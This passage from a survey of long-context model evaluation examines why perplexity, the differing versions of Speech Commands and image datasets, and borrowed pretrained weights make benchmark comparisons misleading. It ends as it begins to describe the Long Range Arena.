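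They then altered the distant text to test whether the Routing Transformer's predictions depended on it. Shuffling all words more than 2,000 tokens back barely changed overall perplexity, improving it slightly. Replacing that text with a passage from another book gave nearly the same result. They also pasted an exact copy of the upcoming passage into the earlier text. Both models predicted the passage almost perfectly when the copy was within 512 tokens, but lost the benefit when it was more than 2,000 tokens away. The models failed to use the distant copy even though it contained the answer, so a flat perplexity curve doesn't prove that books contain nothing useful further back.

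Theory gives a reason to expect flat curves in any case. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) cites a 2018 result by Sharan and colleagues, which states that if the past and future of a text share a limited amount of information, longer context can improve the average prediction only marginally. Let $I$ be the information, in bits, that everything before a certain point gives about everything after it. The total benefit of that earlier text to the next $\ell$ tokens cannot exceed $I$, so the average benefit per token is at most $I/\ell$. The last of these tokens already have nearly $\ell$ tokens of nearer context, so text further back can help them by no more than this average. If $I$ is 1,000 bits, a model that reads 10,000 tokens trails one with unlimited memory by at most 0.1 bits per token. It is unclear whether $I$ is limited for whole novels, since a long book may keep revealing things that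 bear on its ending.

Newer models keep improving with longer context. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gave three large language models, each with a context window of at least 100,000 tokens, between 2,000 and 64,000 tokens of six PG-19 books. Average loss fell with each increase in context, and perplexity was 8 to 10% lower at 64,000 tokens than at 2,000. The last doubling, from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, lowered the loss by less than 0.01 per token, making 40 to 45% of tokens easier to predict and 35 to 42% harder.

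Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that a large share of tokens benefits from distant text. That reading is generous, because random small changes would also improve about half of the tokens. Their more informative finding is that nouns and adjectives gained most, as did words completing phrases that the added text had repeated often. The models also became more confident as the input grew, whether or not their predictions were right, which Hu and colleagues suggest may explain part of the fall in perplexity.

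The same group's earlier paper shows that a good score on a long text does not require a long context. Hu and colleagues tested Llama 2, which can read only about 4,000 tokens at a time, on 50 books from PG-19. Its average loss was 1.935, lower than the 2.002 of LongLoRA, a version of Llama 2 extended to 100,000 tokens and reading 76,000 at a time. The comparison isn't quite even, because Llama 2's window slid forward with each token while LongLoRA started afresh every 76,000 tokens, and they acknowledge that the sliding window lowers the loss. But only about 5% of LongLoRA's tokens had less context than Llama 2's, which is probably too few to explain the difference.

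YaRN, another extension of Llama 2, had the lowest perplexity of the three long-context models, at 1.878. But when Hu and colleagues asked the models to look up one name in a list of 3,200 lines, YaRN answered correctly 6.5% of the time and LongLoRA 48.5%. Ranking the two by perplexity would therefore mislead anyone choosing a model to find information in long documents.

### Scoring only the tokens that depend on distant text

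A small average gain can matter a great deal if it comes from a few important tokens, such as the murderer's name in a detective novel. If one token in 200 becomes about seven times more likely and the others stay the same, the average loss falls by only 0.01, roughly what Hu and colleagues saw at the last doubling.

The older studies contain some evidence for this. On WikiText-103, Rae and colleagues found that the Compressive Transformer improved on Transformer-XL by 2.6% for words that appear more than 10,000 times in the training articles, and by about 20% for words that appear fewer than 100 times. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, around a tenth of the scored tokens had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier, and the Routing Transformer kept getting better at predicting those as its context grew, up to its limit of about 8,000 tokens. It could also count chapters. When the researchers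 changed "Chapter IV" to "Chapter V" some 2,300 tokens before the real Chapter V, the model's loss on that numeral rose by more than 10, so the probability it gave the numeral fell more than 20,000-fold. Predictions for novels and other continuous books improved with context up to about 5,000 tokens, but they improved less for collections, magazines and other discontinuous works, which made up 31 of the 49 validation books.

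One way to measure such gains is to test models on hand-picked words. LAMBADA, a 2016 dataset, consists of book passages whose last word people can guess from the whole passage but not from its last sentence alone. The passages are at most a couple of paragraphs long, so they provide little evidence about how models use contexts of thousands of tokens.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, automated the selection. A strong language model predicts each token twice, once with the full preceding text $l_i$ and once with only the last $K$ tokens $s_i$. The difference is the gain from distant text,

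$$\text{gain}(x_i) = \ln p(x_i \mid l_i) - \ln p(x_i \mid s_i).$$

A token counts as a key token if its gain exceeds 2, meaning the full text makes it more than about 7.4 times as likely, and its probability given the full text is above $e^{-2}$, about 14%. The second condition excludes tokens that are hard to guess even with the full text. LongPPL is the tested model's ordinary perplexity computed on the key tokens alone. Fang and colleagues set $K$ to 4,096 and used 50 long US government reports, in which fewer than 10% of the tokens had a gain above 2.

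They then compared the scores of several language models with the models' results on three sets of long-context tasks. Lower perplexity should go with better results, so a good measure would have a correlation near −1. Ordinary perplexity was close to useless, with correlations of −0.11, 0.31 and 0.33, while LongPPL had −0.97, −0.85 and −0.83.

The contrast probably overstates how bad ordinary perplexity is. Models with different tokenizers have scores on different scales, as with models A and B, and that alone would weaken the correlation. Fang and colleagues' other experiment avoids this problem by comparing each model only with itself. They gave two models a lookup task at various lengths and calculated perplexity separately for the answer tokens and for the surrounding formula ("the content in line ... is"). Perplexity on the answer tokens followed accuracy closely, but perplexity on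 the formula did not follow it at all.

LongPPL also depends on how it is set up. When Fang and colleagues replaced the strict cut-off with weights that rise gradually with the gain, the correlations shrank to −0.43, −0.21 and −0.17. Changing the model that selects the tokens mattered less, and even a model with 8 billion parameters gave a strong correlation. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) uses the score to compare models that mix several kinds of attention, but leaves out documents with fewer than ten key tokens because they occasionally produced enormous values. The measure also does not help on short texts. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) applied it to short chains of reasoning, with $K$ at 64 and 256, and found correlations of about 0.6, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

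Fang and colleagues also trained models with extra weight on the tokens that gain from distant text. On a lookup task, Llama 2 got 24% of the answers right after ordinary fine-tuning on PG-19 and 46% with the extra weight. On scientific papers, the extra weight raised the score only from 14% to 16%. Models can evidently learn more from distant text than they do when training weights all tokens equally, though the benefit varies with the corpus.

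The texts may be part of the problem. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025) cites the view that perplexity may be a sound measure and that the data contain too few long-range dependencies. Deng et al. (2026), in *Beyond Length*, offer some support for this. They selected training texts in which distant context is essential, used them to extend a Llama 3 model's context from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, and report substantial improvements on long-context tests.

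## One dataset name, several tasks: Speech Commands, CIFAR-10 and small ImageNet

Preparing a text corpus differently can change the score, but the model still has to predict the same text. With some sound and image datasets, researchers have changed the task itself but kept the dataset's name. The clearest case is Speech Commands, which contains recordings of single spoken words. S4's developers chose it as their real-world test of long-range dependencies.

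Warden (2018), in *Speech Commands*, published 105,829 recordings of 35 English words by 2,618 speakers. Each lasts a second or less, and at 16,000 samples per second a full-length clip is a list of 16,000 numbers. The download includes fixed lists of recordings for tuning models and for the final test, so that different groups' results can be compared. The suggested task, modelled on a device that waits for a spoken command, is to label each clip as "yes", "no", "up", "down", "left", "right", "on", "off", "stop", "go", silence or any other word. The sequence-model papers discussed below all use other tasks.

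### Ten words as sound features

Kidger, Morrill and colleagues (2020) introduced a smaller version of Speech Commands in *Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Irregular Time Series*. They had designed their model, the Neural CDE, for data with gaps and uneven timing, such as hospital measurements, and wanted to test it on evenly spaced data too. They used 34,975 recordings of ten command words, which gave them classes of similar size. In the full dataset, these ten words have between 3,723 and 4,044 recordings each, compared with 1,557 to 4,052 across all 35 words.

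Warden's counts for the ten command words add up to 38,546, so the subset lacks about 9% of those recordings, probably because some clips are shorter than a second and every series in the subset has the same length. Kidger and colleagues also made their own split of 70% training, 15% tuning and 15% test recordings. Volunteers recorded each command word up to five times, so unless a split keeps each speaker's recordings together, the same voice saying the same word can appear in both the training and test sets. That would make the test somewhat easier.

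Kidger and colleagues converted each clip into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a standard summary of the frequencies present in a short stretch of sound, before giving it to the model. They moved a window of 200 samples along the clip in steps of 100 and kept 20 numbers at each position. A clip became 161 items of 20 numbers, or 3,220 numbers instead of 16,000. Two sounds half a second apart are 8,000 items apart in the raw recording but only 80 in this version. This makes the converted data a poor test of long-range ability, though Kidger and colleagues did not present it as one.

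The Neural CDE scored 89.8%, and its strongest rival, a recurrent network called ODE-RNN, averaged 65.9%. ODE-RNN's standard deviation over five runs was 35.6 points because it sometimes failed to train. Its best run matched the Neural CDE, and Kidger and colleagues concluded that all the approaches could probably be made to work equally well on such data. Later tables include the 65.9% but omit the standard deviation. One such table is in *Efficient State Space Model via Fast Tensor Convolution and Block Diagonalization* (Liang and Li, 2024), which also lists the Neural CDE's 89.8% under "NRDE", the name of a later model.

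### Ten words as raw audio

*Combining Recurrent, Convolutional, and Continuous-time Models with Linear State-Space Layers* (2021) introduced LSSL, the direct predecessor of S4, and reported a new record for it on the ten words as raw audio, with 16,000 items per clip. S4 later reached 98.32% on the same version. The S4 paper's comparison marks LSSL as not applicable or too computationally demanding to run on raw audio with one graphics processor, so LSSL's earlier raw-audio result doesn't appear there.

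On the same ten Speech Commands words, changing the input from MFCCs to raw audio reversed some model rankings. With MFCCs, CKConv, which uses a small network to generate very long convolution filters, reached 95.3% accuracy and S4 reached 93.96%. With raw audio, CKConv fell to 71.66% and S4 rose to 98.32%. Performer fell from 80.85% to 30.77%, and a recurrent network called ExpRNN fell from 82.13% to 11.6%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

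The raw-audio results show that S4 can learn from sequences of 16,000 audio samples where several other models can't. It is less clear that S4 does this by combining distant sounds. MFCCs discard information, which could explain why S4 does better without them. The LSSL paper suggested that its model may in effect learn MFCC-like features, which describe short stretches of sound.

### From ten words back to 35

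*On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models* (Gu, Gupta et al., 2022) went back to all 35 words, as raw audio. A footnote explains that S4 and other earlier work had used the ten-word subset, so the results on the full dataset are not directly comparable. A later version of the S4 paper gives a similar warning. It calls the subset SC10 and asks readers to cite the 35-word results instead, to stop the literature from fragmenting further.

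The table shows how S4 and eSSM, Liang and Li's state space model, scored on the different versions.

| Version of Speech Commands | Items per clip | S4 | eSSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words, MFCCs | 161 | 93.96% | 94.46% |
| 10 words, raw audio | 16,000 | 98.32% | 97.59% |
| 10 words, raw audio, half the sampling rate in the test | 8,000 | 96.30% | 94.23% |
| 35 words, raw audio, two-directional | 16,000 | 96.08% | 96.08% |
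| 35 words, raw audio, causal | 16,000 | 93.60% | – |
| 35 words, raw audio, two-directional, half the sampling rate in the test | 8,000 | 91.32% | 88.83% |

A causal model lets each output depend only on earlier sound, as a speech generator must. A bidirectional model also uses later sound, which is allowed when the whole clip is available. Gu and colleagues tested S4 both ways on the 35-word task, where it scored 96.08% as a bidirectional model and 93.60% as a causal one. That difference of about 2.5 points is larger than the 2.2 points between the bidirectional score and S4's 98.32% on the ten-word task. The original S4 layer was causal, so 93.60% may be the closer comparison, which would make the gap between the two tasks 4.7 points.

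Some of the gap surely comes from the larger vocabulary, since a model choosing among 35 words has more chances to go wrong, and Warden included "tree" because it sounds like one of the other words. But the training also changed. S4's developers trained for up to 150 passes over the ten-word data, while Gu and colleagues trained for 40 passes over the larger set. The two scores therefore don't show how much difficulty the extra 25 words add.

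Confusing the ten-word and 35-word tasks can easily mislead someone comparing models. Liang and Li's 35-word table lists Liquid-S4, another variant of S4, at 96.78%. That is better than S4's 96.08% on the same task, but a reader who remembers S4's 98.32% on the ten-word task would think it worse. The gap between two models can also change with the task. Liang and Li's own model trails S4 by 0.73 points on ten words and ties with it on 35.

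The 35-word version is also weaker evidence of long-range ability than its input length suggests. An ordinary convolutional network scored 95.51%, about half a point less than the two-directional S4, though it needed 26.2 million parameters to S4's 307,000. Each convolutional filter covers 25 items, and the network averages neighbouring outputs in groups of four after each stage, so a filter in the last stage spans about 25 × 64 = 1,600 samples, or a tenth of a second. A network can evidently come close to S4's accuracy by summarising short stretches of sound and then combining the summaries.

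### Half the sampling rate

In the half-rate test, researchers train a model on clips with 16,000 samples, then test it without further training on clips with every second sample removed. The word lasts just as long, but consecutive samples are now twice as far apart in time. S4 and its relatives have a step size that represents this interval, so researchers can double the step size and leave everything else unchanged. An ordinary convolution has no such setting, and the accuracy of the convolutional network above fell from 95.51% to 7.26%, close to the 2.9% expected from random guessing.

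Testing at half the sampling rate is a useful check of whether a model can adapt to recordings from different equipment. It is not a harder test of long-range dependencies, because halving the number of samples also halves every distance in the sequence. *Reparameterized Multi-Resolution Convolutions for Long Sequence Modelling* (2024) ran this test on the 35-word version of Speech Commands with several kinds of long filter. The best kind used only low frequencies, which survive the lower sampling rate. The paper excluded two other kinds because they cannot be rescaled to a new rate, although one of them did well at the normal rate.

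### A 35-word split with ten-word numbers

Liang and Li describe both the ten-word and the 35-word versions of Speech Commands. For the 35-word task, they report 24,482 recordings for training, 5,246 for tuning and 5,247 for testing, a 70/15/15 split. The total, 34,975, is exactly the number that Kidger and colleagues reported for their ten-word subset, while Warden's full dataset has three times as many recordings. The split therefore belongs to the ten-word version.

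Liang and Li write that they follow the preprocessing of S4 and S5, another state space model, so the mistake may be older than their paper. It is probably only in the description, because their score is close to what other models get on the full 35-word set, but anyone who rebuilt the dataset from the description would use only a third of the recordings. Their results table also wrongly gives the length of the MFCC version as 784, the number of pixels in a small picture of a handwritten digit. Their appendix gives the correct length, 161.

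Researchers working on models based on differential equations kept using the ten-word MFCC version after 2022, and their descriptions of it vary. *Trainability, Expressivity and Interpretability in Gated Neural ODEs* (2023) gives the ten words, the 34,975 recordings, the length of 161 and the 70/15/15 split, and names the code that produced the data, which is enough to identify the version.

*Learnable Path in Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2023) describes a balanced problem "among all 35 labels" but lists only nine words, with a total of 34,975 recordings. The list must be incomplete, since Warden counted only 34,666 recordings of those nine words, and the missing word is probably "go". *Stable Neural Stochastic Differential Equations in Analyzing Irregular Time Series Data* (2024) introduces a dataset of 35 words and then describes selecting ten labels from 34,975 recordings,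 as if that number covered all 35 words. These three papers probably used much the same data, but this is hard to establish from their descriptions alone.

### CIFAR-10 in colour and in grey

CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles. Researchers have made at least three sequence tasks out of it. Image generators predict the 3,072 colour values of each image one after another, as in the Sparse Transformer experiments. Some classifiers read an image as 1,024 items, each holding the red, green and blue values of one pixel. Others, including those in the Long Range Arena, read 1,024 greyscale pixels.

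The grey version comes in two forms. Tay and colleagues treated each pixel as one of 256 symbols, like a word in a small vocabulary, while S4 and many later state space models take it as a number. Shades 127 and 128 are almost the same input when they are numbers, whereas each symbol starts with its own list of random values, and the model has to learn from the training pictures which shades are similar.

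Scores differ widely between the two traditions. An ordinary Transformer reached 62.2% on the colour version, while Tay and colleagues measured 42.44% on grey symbols. Colour alone probably explains little of this 20-point gap. S4 scored 91.80% in colour and 88.65% in grey, and Liang and Li, using the same settings for both versions, got 88.12% and 87.25%. Removing the colour lowered these scores by about one to three points. The rest of the Transformer's gap more likely comes from the use of symbols, the size of the models and the training, which different groups did with different settings.

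Another difference is data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the pictures, usually mirror images and slightly shifted crops, to give the model more varied examples. S4's developers compared S4 on colour pixels with ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network that processes the picture as a two-dimensional grid. Without augmentation, S4 scored 91.12% and ResNet-18 scored 89.46%. With it, S4 scored 93.16% and ResNet-18 scored 95.62%. A table that mixes the two kinds of training can therefore put either model first.

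Liang and Li used mirror images and random crops for their grey-scale result and compared it with scores copied from earlier papers. Their 87.25% is still below S4's 88.65%, so augmentation didn't put them ahead of S4. If S4 was trained without augmentation, as seems likely, the gap would probably be larger than the table's 1.4 points if both models were trained the same way.

The image-generation scores on CIFAR-10 have a similar problem. The S4 paper lists its model's 2.85 bits per dimension in one column with the Sparse Transformer's 2.80, the Linear Transformer's 3.40 and an ordinary Transformer's 3.47. The last two scores come from short training runs by Katharopoulos and colleagues, so architecture alone does not explain S4's lead of more than half a bit over them, but the column does not show this difference in training.

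### Two sets of small ImageNet pictures

ImageNet contains more than a million photographs, most of them several hundred pixels wide. Researchers shrink them to 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels so that models that read one value at a time need less computation. The names ImageNet-32 and ImageNet-64 are each used for two different sets, which were shrunk in different ways. Researchers made one in 2016 to test image generators, and another group published the other in 2017 as a small dataset for classification.

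The method of shrinking images matters because models score better on these tasks when pixels are easier to predict. Suppose a program reduces a picture from 256 to 64 pixels across, so that each new pixel replaces a block of 16. It can keep one of the 16 or average them all. Averaging removes fine detail, which makes the next value easier to predict. In the extreme case of pure random noise, averaging 16 independent values cuts their spread to a quarter, which saves log₂ 4 = 2 bits per value. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are already similar, so the real saving is far smaller.

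Even a small saving would matter, because models can differ by only a few hundredths of a bit, as Performer and the Sparse Transformer did in Ren and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet-64. The early efficient-Transformer papers don't agree on a source for these images, so comparing their scores would require knowing which files each group used. Sequence length can't identify the files, because it is the same in both sets, and a program written for one set will run on the other without an error.

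## Long-document tasks with borrowed pretrained weights

Most of the speech and image results above come from models that started with random weights. Models for question answering, text classification or summarization rarely start that way, because labelled examples are scarce and a model pretrained on billions of words does much better. Because pretraining takes a lot of compute, Longformer and BigBird started from the weights of an existing model and were then pretrained further. Their scores on long documents therefore depend on the new design, the borrowed weights and the further pretraining.

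### How Longformer and BigBird got their weights

RoBERTa is a Transformer trained to fill in hidden words, and it accepts at most 512 tokens. Beltagy and colleagues replaced its attention with Longformer's windowed attention and extended its limit to 4,096 tokens by using eight copies of its 512 learned position embeddings. On held-out text from their corpus, RoBERTa's loss on the hidden words was 1.846 bits per character. The converted model's loss was 1.957 before further training and 1.705 after 65,000 updates on long inputs.

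They then fine-tuned both models by training them further on each task's labelled examples. Longformer scored higher on all six tasks. The gap was 0.4 points on IMDB (film reviews), 0.9 on TriviaQA (trivia questions with Wikipedia articles as evidence), 2.6 on WikiHop (questions that require combining several documents) and 7.4 on Hyperpartisan (spotting extremely partisan news articles). Hyperpartisan has only 645 articles, and each evaluation set contained a tenth of them, so the 7.4-point gap amounts to roughly five articles.

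Zaheer, Guruganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Big Bird*, also started from RoBERTa. They continued pretraining on 19 billion tokens of books, news, stories and Wikipedia, compared with 6.5 billion for Longformer, and Beltagy and colleagues put BigBird's pretraining compute at 16 times Longformer's. BigBird's base-sized model scored 78.7 on TriviaQA and Longformer's scored 75.2. The two models also differed in how they encode positions and which tokens attend to the whole input, and only BigBird had an extra training objective. Random connections are the most visible difference between BigBird's attention pattern and Longformer's, but the version of BigBird that Zaheer and colleagues entered on the question-answering leaderboards had none.

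Even the scores for filling in hidden words may not be comparable. Zaheer and colleagues list 1.846 for RoBERTa, 1.705 for Longformer and 1.611 for their best base BigBird model. The first two match the Longformer paper to the third decimal, so they are probably copied from it, and that paper measured them on text held out from Longformer's corpus. Unless BigBird was scored on the same text, part of its lead could be due to easier text.

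### Why two scores cannot separate two causes

Suppose one group reports 80% for architecture A with pretraining 1, and another reports 85% for architecture B with pretraining 2. "Pretraining" here includes the starting weights, the corpus, the objective and the number of updates.

| | Pretraining 1 | Pretraining 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture A | 80 | ? |
| Architecture B | ? | 85 |

Suppose the published scores are 80 for architecture A with pretraining 1 and 85 for architecture B with pretraining 2. If the architecture is responsible for the whole gain, A would score 80 with pretraining 2 and B would score 85 with pretraining 1. If the pretraining is responsible, A would score 85 and B would score 80. The missing scores could also be 88 for A and 77 for B, in which case B is three points worse than A under the same pretraining, and its published score is higher only because its pretraining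 is better. The published scores fit all three cases equally well.

The difference between the two published scores is always the sum of two parts:

$$Y_{B2} - Y_{A1} = (Y_{B2} - Y_{A2}) + (Y_{A2} - Y_{A1}).$$

The first part is the effect of the architecture under pretraining 2, and the second is the effect of the pretraining on architecture A. Both need the missing score $Y_{A2}$. Running that third experiment separates the two effects, but it measures the architecture's effect only under pretraining 2. The fourth experiment, B with pretraining 1, shows whether B's advantage over A is the same under pretraining 1. If it isn't, the effect of the architecture depends on the pretraining.

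Testing just three combinations of design and pretraining corpus can change a ranking. ModernBERT's developers reported in 2024 that it beat an older model, DeBERTaV3, but did not disclose their training data. Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025), in *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, pretrained ModernBERT on the same French corpus as an existing French DeBERTaV3 model. DeBERTaV3 won on all five tasks, scoring 83.0 against 81.3 on question answering. When they pretrained ModernBERT on a second, more carefully filtered corpus, it scored 81.1 on question answering, so the corpus mattered much less than the design. The designs also differ in their pretraining objective, since DeBERTaV3 learns by detecting replaced words and ModernBERT by filling in hidden ones. The result also doesn't show which model is better in English.

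Comparisons are also harder to interpret when the pretraining text resembles the test. Longformer's corpus contained Wikipedia and news, TriviaQA's evidence comes from Wikipedia, and Hyperpartisan consists of news. RoBERTa was also pretrained on Wikipedia, so the overlap probably gives Longformer only a small advantage over that baseline, but the advantage could be large over a model pretrained on something else. BigBird's DNA experiments are a more extreme case. Zaheer and colleagues pretrained the model on the human reference genome, then used a database of human promoters to test whether it could recognize promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. The pretraining did not include the labels, but it probably included most of the real sequences in the test. BigBird scored 99.9 and the best earlier model 95.6, but the comparison does not include a BigBird without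 pretraining. Filling in the table would not fully solve this problem, because a corpus can be better for one test without being better in general.

### What the original papers' own controls show

Beltagy and colleagues were aware of the problem and ran controls on WikiHop. Put together, their accuracies fill all four cells of a table.

| | RoBERTa's original weights | After further pretraining on long documents |
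|---|---|---|
| Chunks of 512 tokens, full attention | 72.4 | 71.7 |
| Inputs of 4,096 tokens, Longformer's attention | 73.2 | 73.8 |

Further pretraining did not help when the model still read in chunks, so it can't explain the gain by itself. Longer inputs raised accuracy by 0.8 points with the original weights and by 2.1 points after further pretraining. This suggests that longer inputs and further pretraining work together, though differences this small could change with another training run. The table covers only one of the six tasks. Its total gain is also smaller than in the headline comparison (1.4 points instead of 2.6), because Longformer's best score came from 15 passes over the training data and these scores come from five.

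For classification, Zaheer and colleagues compared BigBird with a RoBERTa that received only 512 tokens of each document. BigBird scored 4.9 points higher on scientific papers, all of which exceed 512 tokens, and 0.2 points higher on IMDB, where 14% of reviews do. On GLUE, a collection of short language tasks, it mostly scored slightly below RoBERTa. The gains probably came from access to more text, because better weights from the extra pretraining should have improved the short tasks too. This supports using long inputs, but not necessarily sparse attention, since a RoBERTa that read the whole paper in chunks might have gained as much.

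In summarization, the gains from borrowed weights and from longer input depend on the length of the text. The usual score, ROUGE-1, measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one. On short BBC articles, a Transformer with random weights scored 29.6, one with RoBERTa's weights scored 39.9, and BigBird scored 39.5. Borrowed weights added about ten points there, and BigBird's attention brought no further gain. On scientific papers, the three models scored 28.5, 32.0 and 41.2, so most of the gain came with BigBird's longer input.

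Beltagy and colleagues later built a summarizer from the weights of BART, a general-purpose text generator, and compared it with a BigBird model initialized from Pegasus, which was pretrained specifically for summarization. On scientific papers, both scored 46.63, but their model needed inputs of 16,384 tokens to reach that score. With 4,096 tokens, the length they report for BigBird, it scored 44.40. They conclude that reading more text made up for the lack of specialized pretraining, which is plausible. Because the two models started from different weights, the 2.2-point gap at equal length could come from Pegasus, BigBird's attention, or both.

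### Eight kinds of attention with the same pretraining

Xiong, Oğuz and colleagues, in *Simple Local Attentions Remain Competitive for Long-Context Tasks*, compared eight efficient kinds of attention under the same pretraining. They put each into the RoBERTa-large architecture and trained it from random weights on the same long documents, for 100,000 updates of about a million tokens each. They adjusted each design to use close to 16 gigabytes of memory on a 4,096-token input. They didn't borrow pretrained weights partly because some designs can't use them. In early trials, starting from RoBERTa's weights put designs such as Linformer at a significant disadvantage to those closer to ordinary attention.

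| Attention | Perplexity in pretraining | TriviaQA (F1) | Document retrieval | Hyperpartisan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, with overlap into neighbouring blocks | 3.39 | 72.9 | 85.0 | 95.0 |
| Sliding window, as in Longformer | 3.47 | 70.7 | 83.2 | 95.3 |
| Long-Short (local attention plus summaries) | 3.36 | 71.4 | 84.5 | 91.5 |
| Sinkhorn (learned sorting) | 4.03 | 68.5 | 80.9 | 95.0 |
| Reformer's hashing | 3.63 | 67.5 | 83.6 | 92.2 |
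| Linformer | 4.14 | 65.2 | 80.3 | 88.7 |
| Nyström (approximation from sampled positions) | 3.79 | 57.3 | 83.1 | 89.5 |
| Performer | 5.58 | 31.9 | 66.8 | 94.9 |

F1 measures how closely the words in a model's answer match those in the right one, and the retrieval score is higher the nearer the right document ranks to the top of the list. The simple block pattern scored highest on both tasks. The same eight kinds of attention averaged between 59.3% and 61.7% on three text tasks from the Long Range Arena, which use no pretraining, so those tasks hardly distinguished them.

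The block pattern succeeded on TriviaQA with the help of global attention, so its success does not show that the task is purely local. Xiong and colleagues let the question tokens and the whole document attend to each other. The model still scored 73.2 without overlap between blocks, but only 61.0 without these global tokens as well. The score also rose with block size, from 68.9 with blocks of 64 tokens to 73.2 with 256, but only to 73.5 with 512. In document retrieval, removing both the overlap and the global tokens helped slightly, although the model could then use only the first 256 tokens of each document. The documents are Wikipedia pages, whose subject is usually clear from the opening.

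In their last experiment, they gave a block model without overlap RoBERTa's weights and trained it further with a quarter of the batch size and about two thirds of the updates. It scored 77.9 on TriviaQA. Longformer scored 77.8 in the same pipeline but trained at less than half the speed. The same kind of block model scored about 73 when it started from random weights, so RoBERTa's weights added more than four points, while replacing Longformer's windows with blocks barely changed the score.

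Xiong and colleagues apparently pretrained each design only once, and a longer run or another corpus might suit a different design. They matched the designs on memory use rather than speed, and the block model processed about half as many words per second as Linformer. When they gave the faster designs the same training time as the block model, the block model still had the lowest perplexity.

### Which tasks gain from long inputs

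Qin and colleagues did no pretraining because it would have taken far more computing power. They compared whole and chunked inputs using each model's existing weights, so the comparison can't rank architectures. They say it remains unclear how the results would change if every model were pretrained from scratch in the same way.

The gains varied widely between tasks. In coreference resolution, finding the expressions that refer to the same person or thing, Longformer scored 77.4 with 512-token chunks and 76.3 with whole documents. The longer range did not help even on pairs of mentions that lie far apart. In judging whether a document supports a statement, RoBERTa did best with only 128 tokens, at 49.0, while BigBird fell to 18.1 when given the whole document. Summaries of government reports improved from 53.9 to 56.6, and summaries of television episodes improved by less than a point.

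The largest gains came on two question-answering datasets. On Qasper, which asks about research papers, the Longformer built from BART's weights scored 8.4 with chunks of 512 tokens, 18.8 with the full paper and 28.6 when the question's tokens also had global attention. BART itself scored 26.3 with only 1,024 tokens, so much of Longformer's 20-point gain made up for a very low starting score. On TriviaQA, Longformer scored 63.9 with chunks, 63.7 with the full document and 73.0 with global question tokens. How strongly this nine-point jump supports long-range attention depends on how the chunked baseline receives the question. Qin and colleagues describe cutting up the input sequence, which would leave the question in the first chunk only. Beltagy and colleagues repeated the question in every chunk, and their RoBERTa scored 74.3, within a point of their Longformer. If the missing question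 explains the jump, most of the gain came from letting the model compare every passage with the question, and repeating the question in each chunk can achieve much the same thing.

Qin and colleagues also loaded RoBERTa's weights into Performer, which approximates standard attention. It scored 21.1 on TriviaQA, against 63.5 for RoBERTa itself. When they replaced the layers of a trained model with Performer layers one at a time, the model's coreference score fell from 78 to about 20 as small approximation errors built up. Borrowed weights therefore put a design that computes attention differently at a disadvantage, but they don't fully explain Performer's low scores, because it also came last on TriviaQA when Xiong and colleagues trained it from scratch.

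### The case for testing models after pretraining

The Long Range Arena excludes pretraining, partly to avoid these problems. The objection is that almost everyone who uses a language model uses a pretrained one, so a test without pretraining may rank designs by an ability that hardly matters in practice. For someone who just wants to classify long contracts, Longformer with RoBERTa's weights is a real option, and the relevant comparison is with RoBERTa.

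Architectures may also differ in how much they gain from pretraining. In *Are Pre-trained Convolutions Better than Pre-trained Transformers?*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) trained a Transformer and three convolutional models of about the same size, with and without pretraining on the same web text. On IMDB without pretraining, a lightweight convolution scored 85.88% and the Transformer 84.81%. With pretraining, the Transformer led by 94.16% to 93.60%. On a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, the Transformer led by 91.93% to 91.05% without pretraining, but the convolution led by 93.61% to 91.46% with it. The ranking of models trained without pretraining can therefore change after pretraining, in favour of either architecture.

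Tay and colleagues found that at least one pretrained convolution beat the pretrained Transformer on six of seven classification tasks. This slightly overstates the convolutions' advantage, because the Transformer had to beat the best of three convolutions and some test sets were small (one had 359 tweets). Most of the texts were also short. The lightweight convolution covers seven tokens per layer, so its 12 encoder layers reach only 36 tokens in each direction, although the part of the model that produces the answer still used attention over the whole input. The convolutions did much worse on tasks that require comparing two texts. They scored about 75% at judging whether one sentence follows from another, against 84% for the Transformer. Adding one attention layer raised their score to about 83%.

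The obvious compromise is to pretrain every architecture on the same data, but recent work on hybrids, which mix attention with recurrent layers such as state space models, shows that this is hard. Published checkpoints are rarely matched closely enough. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) compares three NVIDIA models with the same reported training data, settings and budget of 3.5 trillion tokens, but can't isolate the effect of recurrence because the models differ in several other design choices. To match its models more closely, *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (2025) retrains them from scratch, on 100 billion tokens each and with at most about 1.3 billion parameters.

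That scale may be too small to reveal differences between architectures. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that carefully tuned architectures score nearly the same on standard benchmarks at that scale. In 64 larger runs, on one to two trillion tokens, adding direct connections between neighbouring tokens raised Transformers' average score on 13 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.5 points. The choice of corpus can matter more. With the same model size and token budget, NVIDIA found differences of three and seven points between corpora on a similar average. One of the largest runs costs roughly $100,000, so most groups cannot afford to test every combination of architecture and corpus.

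Matched pretraining also doesn't help if the benchmark hardly tests the ability being compared. Some of Allen-Zhu's linear models, whose computation per token does not grow with input length, matched or beat Transformers on the standard benchmarks. But they all scored below Transformers of the same size when they had to recall a birth year from a few short statements scattered among 500 unrelated tokens.

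## The Long Range Arena: design, rules and first results

The Long Range Arena (LRA) was the main attempt to replace these scattered tests with one testbed. Tay and colleagues released it with six tasks, the code to run them and scores for eleven models. These were the ordinary Transformer, nine efficient Transformers and a baseline in which each token attends only within its own block of the input.

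### Six design aims

The six aims were generality, simplicity, difficulty, long inputs, diversity and low cost. Each of them answers a weakness in the earlier tests.

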